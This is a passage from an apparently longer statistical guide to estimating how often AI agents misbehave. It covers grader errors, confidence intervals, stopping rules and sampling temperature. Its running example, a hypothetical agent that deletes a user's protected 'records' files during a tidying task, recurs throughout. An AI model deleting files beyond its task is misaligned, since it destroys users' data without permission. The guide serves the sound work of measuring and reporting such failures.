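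False positives also make it harder to tell whether a fix worked. If a new system prompt ended the deletions, the apparent rate would fall only from 0.59% to 0.50%. By the formula in the previous section, detecting that drop with 80% power takes about 106,000 runs per arm, compared with 7,800 with a perfect grader.

### How accurate model graders are

Most published error rates are worse than the ones in this example. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from two reviewers were similar, and tested it on 164 pairs with known answers. GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar (3.2%). For a one-in-1,000 behavior, about 97% of the flags from a grader with those error rates would be false. Because the test was small, its results are compatible with a true false-positive rate from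 about 0.7% to 9%. Showing that a grader's false-positive rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 verified non-hits with no false flags.

Graders also differ in the direction of their errors. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, compared four model graders with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, by a ratio as high as 20 to 1 for Fanar, while ChatGPT did the opposite. One grader's safety filter blocked it from judging some items, disproportionately violations, so a laboratory that excludes unjudged runs from its count may be excluding real violations.

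The closest match to the worked example is *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), in which an author reread a sample of automatically flagged messages without seeing the model grader's verdicts. In one category of a word-list flag, only 16.4% of the flagged items were genuine (95% interval 8.9% to 28.3%). The author accepted nine items in that category, and the model grader accepted six. Counts this small can show that most flags were false, but they can't establish whether the author or the model grader was more accurate.

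Dobi and colleagues report that their grader's accuracy on expert-labeled test sets was within about 3.2% of human reviewers'. This suggests the grader is generally competent, but for a rare violation the false-positive rate on ordinary content matters most, and Pinterest keeps the policy-specific figures confidential.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the laboratory knows s and f, it can solve the equation for the apparent rate to recover the true one:

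p = (a − f) / (s − f).

In the example this is (0.005895 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005) = 0.001, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimating s and f from a calibration set of runs that both people and the grader have labeled.

The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from the runs and from the calibration set. With n graded runs, m₁ calibration runs that are hits and m₀ that are not, its variance is approximately

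[a(1 − a)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)².

For a rare behavior, p² is tiny, so the middle term hardly matters and the last one dominates. With 100,000 runs and both error rates known exactly, the standard error is about 27% of the true rate, compared with 10% for a perfect grader. If the laboratory has to estimate f from 1,000 verified non-hits, the standard error rises to about two and a half times the true rate. Reducing f's contribution to 10% of the true rate would take more than 600,000 verified non-hits, which defeats the purpose of using a model grader.

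Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide human labels between hits and non-hits. In this case the best division is about 235 non-hits for every hit. That helps, but it can't make an estimate reliable if the estimate depends on subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

With 1,000 non-hits in the calibration set, the estimated false-positive rate will exceed the apparent rate about a third of the time, making the corrected rate negative. Lee and colleagues cut their interval off at 0 and 1, and *From Alarms to Probabilities*, on detecting machine faults, sets negative estimates to zero. A reported rate of 0% may therefore mean only that the estimated false-positive rate exceeded the apparent rate, so the laboratory should publish the interval too. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example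 in which 12 of 225 people (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, and its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the calibration study included only 32 uninfected people.

The correction also assumes that s and f are the same in the calibration set as in the runs under study. For rare behaviors, a tiny shift can invalidate the correction. If a new system prompt makes the agent mention "records" more often and the false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, the increase is as large as the true rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that error rates measured on one model's answers can mislead when applied to another's. With Mistral Large grading biology questions, s − f was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. Using one calibration for both models reversed the sign of a comparison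 in biology, and the resulting interval excluded the true value. The laboratory should therefore calibrate separately for each model and prompt that it compares.

Other estimators use the human labels directly. PPI++ starts from the hit rate among human-labeled runs and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts on the rest. Fiedler found that its performance degrades less when the grader is weak. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate from a small human-labeled set and a large machine-labeled one. Neither method removes the shortage of hits, because at a rate of one in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 human-labeled runs contains one hit on average.

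Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example it is 85% of the measured rate, so their rule would apply the correction. But the correction is least stable when the two rates are this close, so reading the flagged runs is a better use of human time.

### Reading the flagged runs and auditing the rest

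If people read all 590 flagged logs and reject the 500 false ones, 90 confirmed hits remain, for a rate of 0.09% with a relative standard error of about 11%. At five minutes a log, this takes about 49 hours. The laboratory then no longer needs to know f. Because the grader missed ten hits, 0.09% is still an estimate of s·p and slightly underestimates p.

To estimate how many hits the grader missed, the laboratory can draw a random sample of unflagged runs and have people read those too. The sample has to be large, because only 10 of the 99,410 unflagged runs contain a deletion, and a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. By the rule of three, which the next section explains, finding no deletions in 1,000 runs is still consistent with up to about 300 missed hits, more than three times the confirmed number. To establish that the grader caught at least half of the hits, people would have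 to read about 3,300 unflagged runs and find no deletions.

The audit requires reading fewer logs if the laboratory can rule out most unflagged runs by other means. An agent that deletes files through logged commands can't have deleted anything in a run without a command that touches "records". If only 5,000 of the unflagged logs contain such a command, reading a sample of 1,000 of them and finding no hits limits the number missed to about 15. Without such a rule, Dobi and colleagues sample more heavily from items that a separate model scores as risky, then weight each item to correct for the uneven sampling. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. AISI had only 122 runs, so it could review all of them with automated scanning and expert reading.

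Human readers make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if people's labels are wrong, the measured sensitivity describes agreement with those people, not with the truth. Known human error rates allow a correction, but only if human and grader errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. That is doubtful when the same ambiguous logs lead both to make errors. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, the reviewer's false-positive rate was 58% on a blind test of the hardest cases, while the researchers assumed 5% to 10% for easier groups. Flagged logs contain many hard cases, so at least two people should read each one independently, with a written rule for settling disagreements.

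For its own runs, the laboratory can avoid most of this work by saving a copy of the folder before and after each run. A program can then compare the copies to see if a file is missing, and people need to read only the cases that this comparison can't resolve, such as blocked attempts.

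## Confidence intervals and stopping rules for reproduction rates

A reproduction rate should be reported with its uncertainty, and the right way to calculate that uncertainty depends on how the laboratory decided when to stop running the model. In the running example, suppose the laboratory uses its first 1,000 runs on the engineer's folder, which produced two hits, to decide what counts as a hit. It then fixes that definition and makes 1,000 new runs, in which the agent deletes protected files three times, for an observed rate of 0.3%.

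As in the section on run counts, the runs are independent draws on one scenario and the grader makes no mistakes.

### What a 95% interval means

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a count of hits. If many laboratories ran the same experiment and calculated the range by the same procedure, about 95% of their ranges would contain the true rate. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that the true rate lies inside any one laboratory's range.

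The interval also doesn't predict the result of the next experiment. If the true rate were exactly 0.3%, a second laboratory making 1,000 runs would see no deletions about 5% of the time, and that result would not contradict the first. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so the true rate can be well outside it if the grader is wrong or the model or folder is different.

The share of repeated experiments whose interval contains the true rate is the procedure's coverage. For n runs with true rate p, it is

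coverage = Σ C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ × I(x), summed over x = 0, 1, …, n,

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to place x hits among n runs, and I(x) is 1 if the interval computed from x hits contains p and 0 if it does not. Hits come in whole numbers, so coverage jumps as p changes, and no simple method gives exactly 95% at every rate.

### Four intervals for three hits in 1,000 runs

The table lists four common methods. Its last column applies the coverage formula to 1,000 runs in which the behavior's true rate is one in 500.

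| Method | 95% interval for 3 hits in 1,000 | Coverage at a true rate of 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation (Wald) | −0.04% to 0.64% | 86% |
| Wilson | 0.10% to 0.88% | 95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.06% to 0.87% | 98% |
| Jeffreys | 0.08% to 0.80% | 98% |

The normal approximation takes the observed rate p̂ = x/n and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

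With three hits, the lower limit of the 95% Wald interval is negative, which is impossible for a rate. With no hits, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated that with about 600 trials of a one-in-1,000 event, this interval contains the true rate 45.2% of the time. Nearly all the failures come from experiments with no hits, which happen 55% of the time.

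Wilson's method also uses a normal approximation, but it asks a different question of each possible rate p: is the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors of p, if p itself determines the standard error? The interval contains every p that passes. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4).

The interval is centered at 0.49% rather than 0.3% because the method in effect adds about two hits and two non-hits to the data. This keeps the lower limit from going below zero.

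The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. In the section on run counts, it gave the range of one in 20,000 to one in 90 for the engineer's own report.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It updates the prior used for planning with three hits and 997 non-hits, then takes the middle 95% of the resulting Beta(3.5, 997.5) distribution. Anyone who accepts that prior can say that the true rate lies between 0.08% and 0.80% with 95% probability. Statisticians who don't accept it still use the interval because its coverage is good at most rates.

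### Choosing among them

Clopper–Pearson is the method to use when a laboratory must guarantee at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. He shows that the guarantee makes the interval about 1/n wider on average than those from other good methods, whatever the rate. With 1,000 runs that is 0.1 percentage points, which hardly matters for a rate of 30% but is a third of a rate of 0.3%. According to McGrath and Burke, estimating a rate of one in 1,000 to within 40% of its value takes about 34,000 runs with Clopper–Pearson and 25,000 with Wilson.

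The Wilson interval is a sensible default for most other purposes. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) compared the methods for detector measurements, which pose the same counting problem. The Jeffreys interval had the average coverage closest to its stated level, but its coverage was zero at some combinations of rate and sample size. The Wilson interval's average coverage was slightly above its stated level, and its coverage never fell to zero.

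The Jeffreys interval has zero coverage at very low true rates because its lower limit is never zero. With no hits in 1,000 runs, the limit is about one in 2 million, and any hits raise it, so every possible interval misses a true rate below that. Setting the lower limit to zero when there are no hits fixes this.

Wilson's interval has its own weakness at low rates. With one hit in 1,000 runs, its lower limit is about one in 5,700. If the true rate is just below that, every experiment with a hit gives an interval that excludes the true rate, and coverage drops to the 84% of experiments that have no hits. A laboratory that expects far less than one hit, gets one, and wants to claim that the rate is at least some value should use the Clopper–Pearson lower limit instead.

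A third option suits laboratories that already know the behavior is rare. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) describes a way to shorten the Clopper–Pearson interval until its average coverage, weighted by prior beliefs about the rate, is 95%. For rates close to zero, the adjusted interval had better coverage and a shorter expected length than the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. However, its coverage may be poor if the true rate is far from what the laboratory expected.

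The choice of interval method matters much less once there are enough hits. McGrath and Burke studied four methods, including Agresti–Coull (a simplified Wilson interval) but not Jeffreys, and found that they had similar coverage when the margin of error was at most half the rate, which requires about 15 expected hits. Even the normal approximation then covers the true rate about 93% of the time. With fewer hits, the normal approximation is suitable only for planning.

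With software, the better methods are as easy to use as the bad one. *evalci*, a Python library by Chandrahas (2026), computes Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals from a table of evaluation results. According to its documentation, both apply only to independent yes-or-no scores.

### No hits: the rule of three

A series with no hits still sets an upper limit on the rate. The 95% limit is the rate at which a clean series would have had only a 5% chance:

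(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the equation for the number of runs needed to see a behavior, solved for p instead of n. As before, taking logarithms for small p gives np ≈ 2.996, or

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a laboratory that sees no misbehavior in 1,000 runs can put the rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the exact form of the rule to software that flags AI-written text, and finds that putting the false-alarm rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes at least 2,995 documents without a false alarm.

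The 3 in 3/n comes from a one-sided 95% limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. This is reasonable for a laboratory that only wants to say how high the rate could be. The upper ends of the two-sided 95% intervals are 3.7/n for Clopper–Pearson, 3.8/n for Wilson and 2.5/n for Jeffreys, so a report should name the method even when the count is zero.

In the running example, the small-folder scenario produced no deletions in 1,000 runs, and its rate was entered as 0% in the first section, but the upper confidence limit on that rate is 0.3%. Because 80% of real tidying jobs resemble this scenario, it could contribute up to 0.24 percentage points to the field rate, more than twice the total estimate of 0.1%. It is the largest source of uncertainty about the field rate.

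In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) encountered the zero-hit problem in a case where they could calculate the true rate. They tested simple programs, not language models, on workflows of eight operations. In one version, four operations had to come before the other four. One program ordered the operations at random, which gave it a 4! × 4!/8!, or one in 70, probability of success. It never succeeded in 256 trials, an outcome with a probability of about 2.5%.

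Anand and colleagues had planned to show uncertainty with a bootstrap, which redraws the recorded results many times with replacement and measures how much the recomputed rate varies. Redrawing from 256 failures can only give 256 failures. The planned band was for the program's average completion rate over four versions of the task. The program always completed one version and, in the sample, never completed the other three, so every redraw gave an average of 25% and the band ran from 25.00% to 25.00%. The exact average was 25.37%. The Wilson interval for the 256 trials ran from 0 to 1.48% and contained the true rate of 1.43%. The researchers report that they added the Wilson intervals after seeing the observed rates of zero.

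The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for 0 of 256 is 1.431%, just above the true rate of 1.429%. The Jeffreys limit (0.98%) and the one-sided limit behind the rule of three (1.16%) both fall below it. The one-sided 95% limit had to miss because the chance of seeing 0 of 256 at the true rate was less than 5%.

Counting the trials correctly mattered more than the choice of method. The same 256 random orders recurred in 24 variations of the task, producing 6,144 recorded runs without a success. A laboratory that treated those runs as independent would have calculated a Wilson upper limit of 0.06%, less than one-twentieth of the true rate.

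### Stopping at the first hit

All the intervals so far assume that the laboratory chose the number of runs in advance. Many reproduction attempts work differently: the laboratory runs the scenario until the behavior appears, say on run n, and reports a rate of 1/n. That overstates the rate. With a true rate of one in 500, the median attempt ends at run 347 and reports 0.29%. The average is worse, because a few lucky early hits give enormous figures. The expected value of 1/n is

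Σ (1/n) × p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = −p ln(p)/(1 − p),

which is 1.2% when p is 0.2%, or six times the true rate.

The engineer's report of one deletion in about 500 runs may have arisen this way, if she counted runs up to the one that went wrong and then wrote to the developer. An exact interval for that procedure is 0.005% to 0.74%. If she had fixed the number of runs at 500 in advance, the upper limit would be 1.1%. Neither interval accounts for the selection effect that brought her report to the developer.

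The simplest remedy is to search for the behavior and measure its rate in separate runs. The laboratory searches until it has a hit, keeps the transcript for study, and then estimates the rate only from a new series of fixed length.

### Stopping after a fixed number of hits

A laboratory can also decide in advance to continue until it has r hits, which statisticians call inverse sampling. If the r-th hit comes on run n, the obvious estimate r/n is still too high, by a factor of about r/(r − 1) on average. That is 50% for three hits and 11% for ten. For r of at least 2, the estimate

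(r − 1)/(n − 1)

is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated experiments equals the true rate. The last run is a hit by design and carries no information about the rate, so the estimate leaves it out and uses the r − 1 hits among the first n − 1 runs. The proof takes two steps. The probability of stopping at run n is C(n − 1, r − 1) pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. Multiplying C(n − 1, r − 1) by (r − 1)/(n − 1) gives C(n − 2, r − 2), so the expected value of the estimate is

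p × Σ C(n − 2, r − 2) pʳ⁻¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ = p,

because the terms in the sum are the probabilities of every possible stopping time for r − 1 hits, and they add up to 1.

This design lets the laboratory set the relative precision without guessing the rate. The relative standard error is about 1/√(r − 2), or 35% for ten hits, whether the behavior occurs once in 100 runs or once in 10,000. However, the number of runs required depends on the rate. Ten hits take about 5,000 runs at a rate of one in 500 but 500,000 at one in 50,000, so the plan also needs a maximum number of runs.

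A small change to the Clopper–Pearson method still gives an exact interval. The lower limit is the usual one for r hits in n runs, and the upper limit is the usual one for r − 1 hits in n − 1 runs. If the tenth hit comes on run 4,600, the estimate is 9/4,599, or 0.196%, and the interval is 0.10% to 0.37%. If the laboratory reaches its maximum number of runs with fewer than r hits, the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval is valid.

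### Checking the result while the runs continue

The most damaging habit is to check the interval as results arrive and stop when it looks good. Suppose the developer wants to state that the deletion rate is below one in 1,000. The laboratory keeps adding runs until the one-sided 95% upper limit falls to 0.1%. With no hits, it can stop after 2,995 runs. If a hit occurs first, it continues until the limit calculated with one hit falls to 0.1%, and so on for further hits. The table gives the chance that the laboratory has made the claim by each point when the true rate is exactly one in 1,000.

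| Hits so far | Runs at which the upper limit reaches 0.1% | Chance that the laboratory has wrongly made the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 9.4% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 10.8% |
| 4 | 9,151 | 11.9% |

Each upper limit is correct for an experiment of that fixed length, but the laboratory gets several chances to be wrong, and by 9,151 runs its real error rate is more than twice the stated 5%. With no maximum number of runs, it would be certain to make the false claim eventually.

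A laboratory that plans to check its results five times can divide the 5% risk of error among the checks and use a 99% limit at each. It then needs 4,603 clean runs to claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A confidence sequence allows any number of checks. It gives an interval after each run, and the chance that any of these intervals misses the true rate is at most 5%. The laboratory can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and report the latest interval.

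One way to construct such a sequence is through a betting game. To test whether the rate could be as high as u, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets before every run that the run will be clean. After run i, her wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(u − hᵢ),

where hᵢ is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of her bet. Clean runs raise her wealth slightly and hits cut it sharply. If the true rate is p, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(u − p). When p is at least u, this is 1 or less, so the game is fair or tilted against her. A gambler in such a game has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, she could walk away at $20 and come out ahead on average, which a fair game does not allow. So if her wealth does reach $20, the laboratory can reject u with 95% confidence, whenever that happens. The upper limit after each run is the highest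 u that the laboratory has not rejected.

The size of the bet, λ, affects how quickly this works. When u is 0.1% and λ is 1, a single hit cuts the gambler's wealth by 99.9%. When λ is 0.5, a hit halves it, and recovering takes about 1,400 clean runs, but wealth grows half as fast between hits. Averaging the wealth over all values of λ from 0 to 1 avoids having to choose one. With no hits, the average reaches $20 when nu is about 4.5, so the rule of three becomes a rule of 4.5. Supporting the developer's claim would take about 4,500 clean runs, roughly the same as with five planned looks. With three hits in 1,000 runs, the upper limit would be about 1.1%, against 0.77% for the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. A laboratory that can commit to a fixed number of runs should do so, and use confidence sequences only for tests whose length it can't settle beforehand.

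### Failures of a kind not yet seen

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the same betting argument to bound a different quantity, the probability that the next run will show a type of failure that testing has not yet revealed. In the running example, the agent's first deletion of a protected file would count as a new type, and so would its first email to the wrong person, but a second deletion would not. The bound does not measure how often the known deletions occur, which still requires a reproduction rate.

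The laboratory supplies one rule for deciding whether a run failed and another for deciding whether the failure is new. The method counts a run that fails in a new way as a hit in the betting game. The probability of a hit shrinks during testing because each discovery leaves fewer types unseen, so an upper limit on an earlier value is also an upper limit on all later ones. Early runs reveal many new types, which would ruin a gambler who bet from the start. Li and colleagues therefore average over gamblers who begin at different runs, with less weight on later starts.

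The researchers tested their bound on SWE-Chat, a collection of real coding-agent sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol judged which sessions contained failures, and the researchers grouped these into 538 types. They then ran 1,000 trials, each drawing sessions at random from a pool for which they could calculate the true probability of an unseen failure. This probability fell from about 15% to below 10%. In 97.3% of trials, the bound stayed above the true probability throughout the first 3,000 sessions. It was also tighter than limits based on the classical Good–Turing estimator, which estimates the chance of a new type from the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once.

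The bound took 3,045 sessions on average to fall below 10%. Bringing it below one in 1,000 would take at least about 4,500 sessions even if none failed, and many more if new types of failure kept appearing. The bound also depends on how finely the laboratory divides failures into types. If "the agent damaged the user's files" is a single type, file damage after the first deletion doesn't count as new, and the bound falls faster than it would if emptying, overwriting and deleting files were separate types. Li and colleagues add that the method ignores severity, so a rare catastrophic failure counts the same as a rare trivial one.

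### What a report must state

Developers' published safety documents often lack the information needed for any of these calculations. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for one zero or near-zero result from each of eight AI developers in documents dated January 2025 to August 2026. Most of the claims concern dangerous capabilities, not misbehavior, but the counting problem is the same.

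Three claims included counts, but in different units. OpenAI reported 0 successes in 10 attempts at one task for o3-mini, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per attempt. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 0 of 4 challenges, with 30 attempts allowed on each. Google DeepMind reported 0 of 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 5 to 30 attempts on each. The upper limit on the success rate per attempt is 9.5% for a challenge with 30 failed attempts and 45% for one with five. The 4 and the 13 count challenges, so neither can be used as n in the rule of three to bound a per-run rate.

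The claims Singh selected from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator, and he found no qualifying document from Mistral. Microsoft reported a 0% defect rate on self-harm for Phi-4-Mini. The upper limit would be 5.8% if that meant 0 of 50 and 0.03% if it meant 0 of 10,000. If Microsoft rounded to whole percentages, 0% could have meant 49 failures in 10,000. Singh selected one claim per developer by a fixed rule, so his audit doesn't show how common such omissions are. A denominator missing from a claim may also appear elsewhere in the developer's documents.

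A reader needs the following items to interpret a reproduction rate. The right-hand column gives them for the new series on the engineer's folder, with invented details where the example has not yet supplied them.

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The engineer's folder and instruction; one scenario, no variants |
| Model and settings | Exact model and agent version, system prompt and tools as in her job; temperature 1.0, the product's default |
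| Criterion for a hit | At least one file present in "records" at the start is missing at the end; fixed before the series began |
| Grader | A program that compares the two file lists; no known errors under this criterion |
| Runs | 1,004 started; 4 lost to server errors before the agent's first action, and replaced; 1,000 counted |
| Independence | A fresh copy of the folder for each run; nothing carried over between runs |
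| Stopping rule | 1,000 completed runs, fixed in advance; nobody looked at the results before the end |
| Hits and rate | 3 in 1,000, or 0.3% |
| Interval | 95%, two-sided, Wilson: 0.10% to 0.88% |
| Other runs on the scenario | 1,000 earlier runs with 2 hits, used to settle the criterion and left out of the rate |

A report needs to explain lost runs because some of them may have been hits. If the four server errors had come after the agent began deleting files, the laboratory would have had to count those runs, and treating all four as hits would have more than doubled the rate. The report should also include the earlier runs so that readers can check that the laboratory did not choose the better of two series.

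The laboratory could write, "We ran one scenario 1,000 times independently, a number fixed in advance, and the agent deleted at least one protected file in 3 runs (0.3%; 95% Wilson interval 0.10% to 0.88%)."

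## Temperature and inference nondeterminism

In the new series of 1,000 runs, the agent deleted protected files three times at temperature 1.0, the default in the engineer's product. At another temperature, the same model on the same folder might delete them far more often, or never. Even at temperature 0, the runs would not be identical, because the computing system adds small differences of its own.

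### What temperature does to a single choice

Before each token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token it could produce next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between tokens, so the likely ones become likelier still, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply picks the token with the highest logit. This is greedy decoding.

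Suppose that at one point in the tidying job, the next token commits the agent to either listing the files in "records" or deleting them, and that deletion has a probability of one in 1,000 at T = 1. By the formula, the ratio of the deletion probability to the listing probability is exp((z₁ − z₂)/T), where z₁ is the logit for deletion and z₂ the logit for listing. If this ratio is r at T = 1, it is r^(1/T) at temperature T. Here r is 1/999, so the ratio falls to about 1/19,000 at T = 0.7.

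| Temperature | Chance of deletion | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.7 | About 1 in 19,000 | 58,000 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1.3 | About 1 in 200 | 610 |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 makes the deletion 19 times rarer, and raising it to 1.3 makes it five times as common. More common branches change less, and a one-in-10 branch becomes only 2.4 times rarer at 0.7. If a single choice of this kind, with a 0.3% chance at temperature 1.0, caused the engineer's deletions, a laboratory that made its 1,000 runs at 0.7 would have had a 78% chance of seeing no deletions.

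The reverse happens when the harmful branch is the most likely one. Suppose that at T = 1 an agent deletes the files with probability 40%, and asks the user, moves the files or skips the folder with probability 20% each. The chance of deletion stays below half at ordinary temperatures, at 36% for T = 1.3 and 47% for T = 0.7. At T = 0 the agent deletes the files every time, because greedy decoding picks the most likely single option even if the safe options are more likely in total.

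### Why agent runs do not scale this way

An agent's run contains thousands of tokens, and a deletion can happen in many ways. The table shows three, each with a rate of about one in 1,000 at T = 1. In the second, the agent has 100 separate opportunities to make the mistake. In the third, it deletes the files only if ten choices in a row go wrong, each with a probability of about one half.

| How the deletion comes about | T = 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
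|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice with a 1-in-1,000 chance | Never | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 100 opportunities with a 1-in-100,000 chance each | Never | 1 in 139,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 71 |
| Ten choices in a row, each going wrong 50.1% of the time | Always | 1 in 995 | 1 in 1,004 | 1 in 1,008 |

In the third case, temperature has almost no effect until it reaches 0, where a one-in-1,000 behavior happens every time. A laboratory can't tell from its hits at T = 1 which case applies. An extra 1,000 runs at T = 1.3 would help, since they would produce about 5 hits in the first case, 14 in the second and 1 in the third.

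Real runs combine these patterns with others. An early token can change which command the agent issues, which changes what the tools return and the probability of every later choice. A higher temperature also makes malformed commands more likely. An agent that fails before it reaches "records" deletes nothing, so the deletion rate can fall as the temperature rises.

Other sampling settings interact with temperature. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ones. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. With top-p at 0.95, the one-in-1,000 deletion in the first table could never happen at any temperature shown, because the safe token always has more than 95% of the probability and is therefore the only token in the set. The ten near-even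 choices would be unaffected. Because these settings can reduce a rate to zero, a report that gives the temperature without them is incomplete.

Models also respond to temperature differently. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked open models multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers agreed. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the share of consistent questions from 53% to 11% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 98% to 94% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy fell from 59% to 43% for the 8B model and stayed at 80.5% for the 70B model. The answers usually required no more than three tokens, so even for the simplest tasks there is no general factor for converting a rate from one temperature to another.

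### Lowering the temperature to reduce variance

Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature so that repeated runs agree, hoping for a less noisy estimate. Miller advises against this unless they are studying the lower temperature itself. He divides the variance of a score into variance between questions, which arises because the model is more likely to succeed on some than on others, and variance between runs on the same question. Repeating runs reduces only the run-to-run variance.

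In his example, each question has a true-or-false answer consisting of one token, and the model's chance of answering correctly, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at T = 1. The variance of x is then 1/12. The run-to-run variance on a question is x(1 − x), which averages 1/6. With K runs per question, the variance that each question contributes is

1/12 + 1/(6K),

which is 1/4 for a single run and approaches 1/12 as K grows. At T = 0, the model always answers correctly if x is above one half and never does if it is below. The run-to-run variance disappears, but x now takes only the values 0 and 1, and its variance is 1/4.

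Lowering the temperature therefore gains nothing when the laboratory runs each question once, because the total variance is 1/4 in both cases. It reduces precision when the laboratory can run each question many times. Repeated runs cut the variance to a third of that value at T = 1 but don't reduce it at T = 0, so the laboratory would need three times as many questions at T = 0 to get the same precision.

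Temperature can also change the mean. If x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean score is 2/3 at T = 1 and 3/4 at T = 0, and the variance between questions rises from 1/27 to 3/16, about fivefold. With rare misbehavior, the shift in the mean is the larger problem. If a single choice decides whether deletion happens, and deletion is the less likely option on every folder, runs at T = 0 wrongly give a rate of exactly zero, with no variance.

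When one token determines the outcome, Miller proposes an alternative, which is to read the model's probability for that token directly. In the two-way choice above, the laboratory would get the probability of 0.001 from one run instead of thousands, and could then use the formula to calculate the rate at any other temperature. This works only if the model answers without reasoning first, so it cannot be used for a full agent run.

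### Which temperature to use

A laboratory that wants to show that a behavior can occur may search at any temperature, and a high temperature often produces rare behavior sooner. Softmax gives every token some probability at every temperature above 0, so a model that performs a deletion at 1.3 could also do so at 1.0, unless top-p or top-k excludes a token the deletion requires. But the probability at 1.0 may be too small to matter, so the laboratory still needs to test at the product's own setting.

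Rates, for one scenario or many, should be estimated from runs at the product's temperature. Both arms of a comparison should also use that temperature, because a new prompt that halves the rate at 0.7 may have a different effect at 1.0. If customers choose their own settings, the field rate is an average over their choices. With 90% of use at 1.0 and 10% at 1.3, the one-choice deletion would occur in 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.49% of runs, or about one in 720. A temperature of 0 is right for a product that runs at 0, and for finding out whether greedy decoding leads to the harmful action.

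Some model developers have begun to restrict users' control over sampling settings. As of October 2025, Anthropic's migration guide for the Claude 4.5 models told users to set either temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can still set all three.

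Losing the temperature setting does little harm to a claim about how often a misbehavior occurs, since the product's users can't change the setting either. But OpenRouter ignores the old sampling parameters instead of rejecting the request, so a laboratory could record "temperature 0" while the model sampled at the provider's default. Sending one open-ended prompt about ten times would usually reveal the error, because greedy answers normally match for many tokens, while sampled answers soon diverge.

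### Why identical settings give different outputs

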